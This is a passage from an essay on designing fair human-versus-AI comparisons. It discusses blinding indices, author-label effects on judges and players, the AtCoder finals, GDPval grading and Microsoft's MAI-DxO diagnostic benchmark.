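|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 239 | 485 | −0.34 |
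| Imitating AI | 32 | 304 | +0.81 |
| Optimising AI | 33 | 302 | +0.80 |

For the imitating AI, for example, the index is (304 − 32) / 336 = 0.81. It is this high largely because most participants suspected a machine whatever they faced. Two-thirds of those who faced a human also guessed AI, so the index alone overstates how easily people recognised the machine.

An evaluator can correct for this general suspicion by comparing how often people guessed AI against each kind of opponent. They guessed AI 90.3% of the time against an AI and 67.0% against a human, a difference of 0.233. Averaging the two indices gives the same result, (0.806 − 0.340) / 2 = 0.233. If everyone had always answered "AI", the indices would have been +1 and −1, and their average would have been 0, as it should be when nobody can tell the difference.

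Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024) argue that Bang's index has considerable weaknesses and propose an alternative. Petroff and Bacak's accompanying software, *Simple Blinding Index for Randomized Controlled Trials*, reports a difference between two proportions with a confidence interval. For the auction, the same type of interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.27. Players could therefore tell the machines from humans to some extent, though much less than the 0.81 suggests. One possible clue is speed, since the AI players took a median of 1.07 seconds to bid and the humans took 0.68.

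Guesses can also mislead researchers about why blinding failed, as Price, Rees and Howick agree. A patient who feels better may guess that they received the drug, even if nothing gave the treatment away. Similarly, a player who loses badly may decide that the opponent must have been a machine. The 2001 version of CONSORT, the reporting standard for medical trials, asked researchers to measure the success of blinding, but later versions dropped the request.

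Asking players after the game whether they faced an AI can't show what they believed during it. A player who became suspicious in round 28 gives the same final answer as one who was sure from the start. The question may also create suspicion, because it reveals that the opponent could have been an AI. Of the people who had read that their opponent was definitely a human, 61.4% guessed AI at the end. They may have doubted the description at once or changed their minds over the 30 rounds. Ferraz and Houf are right that mentioning a human raised prices even though most people ended up suspecting a machine, but they can't say whether those people were suspicious while they bid.

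An organiser can learn more by asking at several points:

- Before the first game, ask players how likely they think it is, from 0 to 100, that the opponent is a machine.
- Repeat the question in a break halfway through, but only to a random half of the players. If that half then plays differently from the rest, the question has affected the play.
- After the last game, ask again, and ask players who suspect a machine when they first did so and why.
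- Ask people who faced humans exactly the same questions, because they show how much suspicion there is without a machine.

Asking players when and why they suspected an AI can identify clues that gave it away, such as the missing unit control groups that StarCraft players noticed on the ladder. Their answers still depend on memory, so the organiser should compare them with the earlier answers.

### Other experiments with labelled opponents

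Researchers can hold an opponent's play constant by replaying a human's moves under a computer label. An earlier team at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology did this with sealed-bid auctions, in which three bidders each submit one secret bid for an item. First, 72 students bid against one another. A week later, 48 other students bid against computer agents that repeated the first group's bids. When an item was worth a lot to them, the students' heart rates rose about 3.9% above the resting level before a bid against humans and 1.8% before a bid against the computer agents.

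The effect on the bids is less certain. The team reported that students bid about 3.1 units less against the computer for items worth 11 to 110 units, but that figure comes from a model that includes heart rate and lets its effect differ between the groups. Without heart rate, the estimated difference is only 0.5 units, with a standard error of 0.9. Replay is also limited to contests in which the opponent's moves don't depend on the player's. In chess, a recorded opponent would make nonsense moves as soon as the player departed from the original game.

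Bonnefon, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used deception to test every combination of actual opponent and label. Their participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate. Each person played a human or a bot and was told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots got more cooperation than humans did, but they lost this advantage when people knew they were bots. People stayed biased against the bots even after many rounds of cooperative play, so a label effect can persist after people have experience with the opponent. Ferraz and Houf's label effects varied from round to round without a clear pattern, so their experiment can't confirm this.

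People can treat an AI differently from a person even when they expect both to behave the same way. Jurgis Karpus and colleagues found in 2021 that people expected AI partners to cooperate about as much as human partners but exploited the AI partners more. An organiser who asked players only what they expected the machine to do would miss such an effect.

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students choose a number from 0 to 100 in groups of three. The prize of £3 went to whoever came closest to two-thirds of the group's average. If everyone expects the others to aim lower and to reason the same way, the answer falls step by step to zero. Most people stop well before that, so people who choose a low number usually expect clever opponents.

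The students chose 29 on average against two other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share choosing zero rose from 4.2% against students to 15.3% against the chatbots. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the chatbots, six explained that the models could reason their way to zero, and four expected the models to cooperate. The game gave no feedback between choices, so the chatbots' behaviour could not have caused the change.

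But every student played against humans first, and people often lower their numbers the longer they think about this game, so half the students should have played against the chatbots first. In three of the four sessions, the students had already made several choices against humans before the relevant one. In those sessions the gap between the averages shrank to 4.1 points, which is not statistically significant. The instructions also called the chatbots "advanced", so the experiment measures the effect of that description, not of the word "AI" alone.

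The students had overestimated the chatbots, which both chose 50. If a student chooses x, the target is

(2/3) × (50 + 50 + x) / 3,

which is about 22 when x is 0 and about 33 when x is 49. Every number below 50 is closer to the target than 50 is, so anyone who chose one won the whole prize. Overestimating the machines cost the students nothing here. Kasparov paid much more for a similar assumption when he resigned a drawn game against Deep Blue.

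The direction of a label effect can also depend on time pressure. In *No rage against the machine*, a bargaining experiment, people under high time pressure accepted offers from computer agents more often than offers from humans, but under low pressure they accepted the computers' offers less often. A label effect measured in fast games may therefore not apply to slow ones.

### Do people try harder against a machine?

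In *The John Henry Effect* (1975), Gary Saretsky suggested that teachers or pupils in a control group may perform unusually if they think an innovation threatens their jobs, pay or status. If they try harder than normal, the innovation looks less useful than it is. Saretsky named the effect after a railway worker who hammered steel drills into rock in the 1870s and, according to American legend, died from working too hard to beat a steam drill after he heard that his employers were comparing its output with his.

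Losing to an AI may affect how people value a human champion's skill, so the champion may try harder than usual. If so, the match understates how well the machine would do against the champion in routine play. To show that this happens, an experiment would have to give the same machine two different labels and compare how well people perform against it under each.

Research on competing with robots measures something else. Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots*, had 60 people work beside a robot arm for ten rounds of two minutes. Both counted the letter G in strings of text and put a block in the matching bin. The robot's speed changed at random between rounds. If the human scored h and the robot r, the human's chance of winning a small cash prize was

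(h − r + 50) / 100.

If the human and the robot each scored 20 points, the human had a 50% chance of winning. If the robot scored 45 instead, that chance fell to 25%, but each extra point the human earned still added one percentage point. A person who cared only about expected winnings would therefore have no reason to slow down when the robot was fast. Yet when the robot's score rose from 5 to 45, the human's fell by an average of 1.72 points, or 8.4%.

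Kshirsagar and colleagues attribute this discouragement to fear of disappointment. Someone with a good chance of winning would be more disappointed to lose, and so works harder. In *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments* (2023), Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues tested this explanation with 60 more people by changing the formula to (h + r) / 100, so that a faster robot helped the human. The discouragement disappeared. Each extra robot point changed the human's score by an estimated +0.023, compared with −0.043 in the competition, a statistically significant difference.

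Neither experiment included human opponents, so the effect comes from the opponent's speed, not its label. It may not be specific to machines. The experiment that inspired the design used only people, and Kshirsagar and colleagues calculate that its participants lost 0.045 points for every point their human rival scored, though that estimate is less certain and the task was different. Some of their own participants barely noticed the robot as a rival, and one wrote that "it's just a counter going up at a steady rate".

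*Rac(g)e Against the Machine* (Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo, 2019) found that people who completed a task in sequence with robots performed worse than people who did it with other humans, although the pay was the same. The robots and humans were colleagues rather than opponents, so social pressure to help a human partner could explain the gap. Together with Ito's finding that people enjoy playing computers less, this gives some reason to expect ordinary participants to try less hard around machines. The evidence that champions try harder against them is mostly anecdotal.

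### The AtCoder finals

AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, held its 2025 World Tour Finals in Tokyo. In the heuristic division, contestants had ten hours to write a program that scored as highly as possible on one open-ended problem. OpenAI sponsored the event and entered a model that worked without human help.

The model led early, lost the lead and regained it, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it at the end and won by 1.81 trillion points to 1.65 trillion, a margin of about 9.5% (Government Technology, *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions*, 2025). He described himself afterwards as "barely alive". heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reports that he had hardly slept during several contests over three days,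 and that he used to work for OpenAI.

The contest can't show a John Henry effect, because Dębiak also had human rivals and might have worked just as hard against them. The scoreboard also gave him information as well as motivation. In an open-ended problem, a rival's higher score proves that a better solution exists, so a contestant who sees it knows that it is worth looking for a new approach, whether the rival is a person or an AI.

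Later contests suggest that effort matters less as the machine's lead grows. An agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI beat all 804 human participants in an AtCoder heuristic contest, using about $1,300 of computing. At the July 2026 finals, the organisers chose a heuristic problem that should have suited humans, but OpenAI's system still won easily. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) quotes Dębiak's guess that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score.

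OpenAI also won the algorithm division, where contestants must find exact solutions. Its system scored 8,300 points to the best human's 4,300 and solved all five problems, although two took hours (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, 2026). Extra effort may have decided the 2025 contest, where the margin was 9.5%, but no plausible amount would have closed the gap in 2026.

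AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) offered 1,000,000 yen for first place and another 600,000 yen, the "Humanity Prevails Award", to a winner who also beat the AI. This would have complicated any study of effort, because contestants who worked harder than usual might have done so for the extra money. An organiser who wants to study the effect of the label should offer the same prize for beating any rival.

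AtCoder could test the label's effect in one of its large online contests by entering an AI and showing everyone its score. Half the contestants would see the entry labeled "AI" and the other half would see "Entrant 805", after everyone had been told that some entrants may be machines. With 400 people in each half, AtCoder would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations in final scores. With the 12 finalists in Tokyo, six in each half, the difference would have to be about 1.6 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. That is far larger than anything the robot experiments found, so the finals could illustrate how the label affects effort but are too small to estimate the effect.

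## Hide from the judges which work is the machine's

At the AtCoder finals, a program scored the entries, and it would have given the same code the same points whoever wrote it. No program can score a short story or a letter of condolence that way. People or other AI systems have to judge such work, and their beliefs about the author can change the score.

### The same work under two labels

To measure this label effect, researchers show identical text to different readers and vary only the author they name.

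Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with about 27,000 people in 2023 and 2024 for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. Readers rated creative writing about 6% lower on average when the label named an AI as the author. A penalty of that size can decide a close comparison. If readers without labels would give the machine's story 5.2 out of 7 and the human's 5.0, a 6% penalty lowers the machine's score to about 4.9, below the human's.

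AI judges have the same bias, and it may be stronger. *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin, 2025) compared versions from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in 99 ways, with versions written by GPT-4. Some readers saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw swapped labels. Labeling a version as human-written raised readers' preference for it by 13.7 percentage points. The same label raised the preference of 13 language models, given the same task, by 34.3 points.

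Labeling poems as AI-written can hide readers' preference for them. For *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had 696 people rate poems by ChatGPT and by well-known poets. Readers who didn't know who wrote the poems rated ChatGPT's higher. Readers who thought an AI had written the poems gave lower ratings than readers who thought a person had, regardless of who actually wrote them. In a companion experiment, people guessed the author correctly 46.6% of the time, worse than chance.

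Replies meant to comfort someone show a similar pattern. In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact*, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) found that AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but that labeling them as AI reduced this effect. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) gave AI-written replies to 6,282 people across nine studies and attributed some of the replies to a human. People rated the "human" replies as more empathic and supportive, but those who suspected that the supposed human had used AI for help gave lower ratings. So even without an AI label, a judge's suspicion can have a similar effect.

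Other studies found no penalty, or one too small to matter. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy, labeled as the work of an expert AI or a human expert, or given no label. The arguments moved people's views by almost ten percentage points, and the label made no significant difference, although more than nine in ten people believed it. In *Third-Party Evaluators Perceive AI as More Compassionate than Expert Humans* (2025), Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that readers preferred AI replies to those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew who had written what.

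These results fit together if the penalty depends on what the reader wants from the work. An argument about tax policy can be judged on its reasons alone, but a message of sympathy also shows that somebody took the trouble to write it. A reader who learns that nobody did has lost something, so on this view marking the message down is not always an error. An organiser who wants to know how well a machine writes should hide the author. But if the aim is to learn how patients will feel about replies from a program, the organiser should disclose the author, because the patients will know.

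### Setting up a blind comparison

Suppose an organiser wants to compare 50 market reports by consultants with 50 by a model. The organiser first removes obvious clues such as names, file properties and any sentence in which the model describes itself, then puts all the reports into one template with the same fonts and headings. Length is harder to disguise, because cutting a long report may remove what made it good. It is better to give both sides the same word limit before they start.

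An organiser could go further and have an editor rewrite everything in one neutral voice. That would hide the source well, but judges would then be marking the editor's prose. This is acceptable if the claim is about the quality of the analysis, but if presentation is part of the job, the organiser should leave the style alone and measure how often it reveals the source.

Judges may also favour whichever report they read first, so the organiser can have the software randomise the order and give each pair to a second judge in the reverse order. Each judge should mark only a few pairs, because someone who has read twenty reports by one model will recognise another.

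After marking, each judge should guess which report came from the machine and say how sure they are. The organiser should then publish the marks separately for reports that judges thought a person wrote and reports they thought a machine wrote.

That split is easy to misread. Say half of the machine's reports are good and deserve 70, half are poor and deserve 50, and judges award exactly those marks. Judges who expect machines to write badly guess "human" for 80% of the good reports and 20% of the poor ones. Among 100 reports, the average mark for those they took for human is

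(40 × 70 + 10 × 50) / 50 = 66,

and for those they took for a machine's it is

(10 × 70 + 40 × 50) / 50 = 54.

The gap is 12 marks although the judges' beliefs changed no marks, because the quality of each report caused the guess. A panel that only guesses would avoid part of this problem, since its guesses would show which reports are recognisable without depending on the judges' marks. To learn how much a judge's belief matters, the organiser can put randomly chosen labels on a few reports, as the label experiments did, send them to extra judges, and explain the false labels afterwards.

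### GDPval and the style that gives a model away

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, follows many of these steps. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including accountants, nurses and film editors. People with an average of 14 years' experience in those occupations wrote the tasks from their own work and supplied finished products such as spreadsheets, slides or legal memos. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation received the request and the reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled products. An expert grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average. Each model tried every task three times, and three people graded each attempt.

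The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the human expert. Because ties count for the model, a model exactly as good as the experts would score more than 50%. If graders called 10% of pairs a tie and split the rest evenly, it would score 55%. Claude Opus 4.1 dates from 2025 and much stronger models have replaced it, so its score is out of date, but researchers still use the method.

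Graders may well have recognised some of the models. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the filenames but left style and content alone, so that graders would see each model's real work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. OpenAI wrote a prompt that made GPT-5 check its layouts, which removed the squares, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. The files were now both better and harder to recognise, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the rise.

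The size of any bias is unknown. If graders recognised the model's work in half of the comparisons, and this lowered its win rate in those by ten points, its overall win rate would be five points too low. Correcting for that would raise Claude's win rate from 47.6% to 52.6%. Graders impressed by polished machine work would have biased the result in Claude's favour.

Blinding can't remove ordinary disagreement, and there was plenty of it. Two experts who graded the same pair agreed 71% of the time. As a rough model, ignore ties and suppose that one product in each pair is really better and that each grader picks it with probability q, independently of the other. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

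q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71,

which gives q ≈ 0.82. A majority of three such graders would be right about 92% of the time, which is a good reason to use several judges.

Averaging the individual verdicts, however, doesn't remove the error. If a model's work is really better in 30% of pairs, single graders will prefer it in about

0.3 × 0.82 + 0.7 × 0.18 ≈ 37%.

Careless or uncertain judges therefore make a weaker side look closer to its opponent than it is. The calculation can overestimate the judges' accuracy, because a prejudice they all share would raise their agreement while making each of them less accurate.

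Expert graders are expensive, so some researchers have replaced them with AI. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the human experts 66% of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare GDPval products. The judge sees cleaned-up content and page images extracted by software, with the candidates' identities hidden and their positions balanced. Three AI judges agreed with one another in 72.3% to 77.2% of pairs.

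That is slightly higher than the agreement between OpenAI's experts, but models with similar training may share the same tastes. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng, 2024) found that models better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more. Removing the author's name doesn't prevent this, because the model recognises the prose. An organiser who uses an AI judge should choose one unrelated to any model in the contest, and have human experts check a sample of its decisions.

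### What Microsoft's doctors were allowed to use

In October 2026 *Science* published Microsoft's comparison of doctors with MAI-DxO, a program that has a language model play a panel of physicians. The test turns published cases into simulated patients. A doctor or a program starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to name one diagnosis. Another model, the gatekeeper, has the case file and reveals only what the doctor or program asks for. If the file lacks a result, the gatekeeper invents a plausible one, so that the doctor or program can't infer from a missing result that the question was off track.

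On 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO named the expected diagnosis 83% of the time. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the program scored 80% and physicians 47%.

So a rule about reference books raised the human score by 14 points, or almost two-thirds. The preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reported only the lower kind of figure, an average of 19.9% for 21 physicians who were barred from using search engines, language models and other online sources. The ban was there because the original cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. But doctors would have that help in any clinic, and readers could easily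 take "four times as accurate as physicians" to describe doctors at work.

The program's lead is too large for that choice to explain. The best physician in the preprint scored 41%, about half the program's score. Too little testing is also an unlikely explanation, because doctors ordered tests costing an average of $2,963 per case, while one version of MAI-DxO reached 79.9% spending about $2,400. The claim is still narrower than it sounds, because all 21 doctors were generalists, who would normally refer such cases, and the *Science* comparison also left out specialists and teams. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that GPT-5 alone scored 78.9% on the hard cases, so most of the program's lead over doctors comes from the underlying model and only about four points from the panel.

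OpenAI's o3 marked the diagnoses in the preprint from 1 to 5 against the published answer, and a mark of 4 or more counted as correct. This is much less open to prejudice than marking an essay, because a diagnosis is a few words long and o3 had the right answer and a rubric. But the version of MAI-DxO that Microsoft compared with the doctors also ran on o3, so the judge could have favoured its own wording.

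Nori and colleagues checked the judge's marking by having Microsoft physicians mark 56 of the program's diagnoses and 56 made by humans. The physicians disagreed with the judge on five of the 112, and thought it had been too strict on four of those. Even if all five errors had been among the program's 56 diagnoses and had favoured it, correcting them would have lowered its score by about nine points. Nori and colleagues don't say whether the physicians knew whose diagnoses they were marking, which matters because the physicians worked for the company that built the program. Nori, Daswani and colleagues have published the judge's prompts and code in *SDBench*, so outsiders can repeat the marking with a different model.

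Nori and colleagues say that the doctors did not learn whether their diagnoses were right, but their description of the physicians' part doesn't say whether the doctors knew that Microsoft would compare them with a program. They may have guessed, since they typed their questions to a language model and were told not to use ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. Some might then have worked harder, and others might have decided that they couldn't win. Microsoft could have found out by asking them at the end.

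### When the opponent is also the judge

When a debate aims to change the other person's mind, that person is both the opponent and the judge. Hiding the machine from the judge therefore means hiding it from the opponent too, and any suspicion that they are debating a machine can affect how the person argues and what they report afterwards.

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5, argued a randomly assigned side in a ten-minute written debate with another person or GPT-4, and then rated their agreement again. Half of the opponents, human and machine, received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political leaning.

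With those details GPT-4 raised the odds of higher agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent. Starting from even odds, 1.812 to 1 is a chance of

1.812 / 2.812 = 64.4%,

which is how often GPT-4 was the more persuasive when the two were not equally so. The 95% interval on the odds was wide, from 26% to 161%. The personal details seem to matter, although the evidence on GPT-4 without them is weak. The preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), puts the gain without them at 21.3%, equivalent to winning about 55% of the time, with a p-value of 0.31. That is compatible with no advantage at all.

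Afterwards the participants guessed whether their opponent had been a person or an AI. Those who had faced GPT-4 guessed correctly about three times in four, while those who had faced a person did no better than chance. People who believed they had debated an AI moved further towards their opponent's view.

The link between believing an opponent is an AI and agreeing with it doesn't show which causes the other. People may concede more readily to a machine, perhaps because losing an argument to a program hurts their pride less. But Salvi and colleagues point out that the cause could run the other way, since someone who has just changed their mind may explain it by deciding that the opponent must have been an AI. The style of the argument could also cause both. Tidy, detailed paragraphs are persuasive, and they sound like GPT-4, so the clearest arguments could both change people's minds and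 make them suspicious, even if the belief had no influence.

Separating these explanations requires assigning the label at random while keeping the actual opponent the same. Gallegos and colleagues came close to this test with their policy arguments and found that the label had no effect. Their result is evidence against the idea that belief drove the agreement, but their participants read one message and had nobody to concede to, so pride had less chance to affect them.

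The human debaters were also a modest test for GPT-4, because they were ordinary participants with ten minutes, arguing a side they had not chosen and might not believe. GPT-4 argues either side equally fluently. The experiment is good evidence of how GPT-4 performs against strangers online, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform against campaigners who believe in their cause and have argued for it many times.

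### Who the humans were and how hard they tried

Even when blind judges compare two pieces of work fairly, the result can mislead if the human one is a poor sample of what people can do. Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that most claims of superhuman performance have this problem. They reviewed 115 human baselines, which are the scores people get on the same test as a model, and concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons. Their checklist covers how researchers design a baseline, recruit and instruct participants, run the test and report the results.

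A more recent audit, *HumanVQA* (2026), examined 101 reports on tests that ask models questions about images, and found that researchers often omit basic facts. Only 49 reports included a human baseline. Of those, only one gave a time limit for the people, and only one gave their screen resolution. Readers of the other 48 can't tell whether people had ten seconds per picture or ten minutes.

Some reporting standards now call for these facts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), written for tests of what AI models know about chemical and biological weapons, recommends that developers report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any difference between the human test and the model's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and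 found that many of the recommended details appeared in some reports but not in others.

Microsoft's preprint does fairly well by these criteria. It gives the number of doctors, their specialties, their median of 12 years' experience, the tools they could use and the time they took. Its description of the group omits their pay and whether it depended on accuracy. That matters because Nori and colleagues asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible, and a doctor trying to do that may settle for a likely diagnosis instead of ordering one more test. The doctors averaged 36 cases each and 11.8 minutes per case.

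Such details can make people perform below their competence. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone recommends putting human-like limits on the machine, putting machine-like limits on people, or giving each side a version of the task that suits it.

Part of the apparent difference between how people and image-recognition programs see comes from how long people can look. Tiny changes to a picture can make a program mistake one object for another, while people notice nothing wrong. But when researchers flashed such pictures for less than a tenth of a second, people made some of the same mistakes.

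The same reasoning applies to Microsoft's test, which took place entirely in a chat window. Doctors are used to seeing, hearing and touching a patient, so the 36% measures their performance in a text format that suits a language model, and their competence may be higher. A few practice cases would help them get used to the format. Letting each doctor consult a specialist would test something closer to what a hospital can do, and Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is with one physician or a whole hospital team.

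Microsoft could test the effect of effort directly by promising half of the doctors a bonus for each correct diagnosis and paying the other half a flat fee. If the bonus raised accuracy from 36% to 46%, an experiment with about 375 diagnoses in each half would detect the difference 80% of the time. The 21 doctors in the preprint made 764 diagnoses, just over the roughly 750 this requires. But the experiment would need more, because each doctor's diagnoses resemble one another and 21 doctors is a small number to split into two groups.
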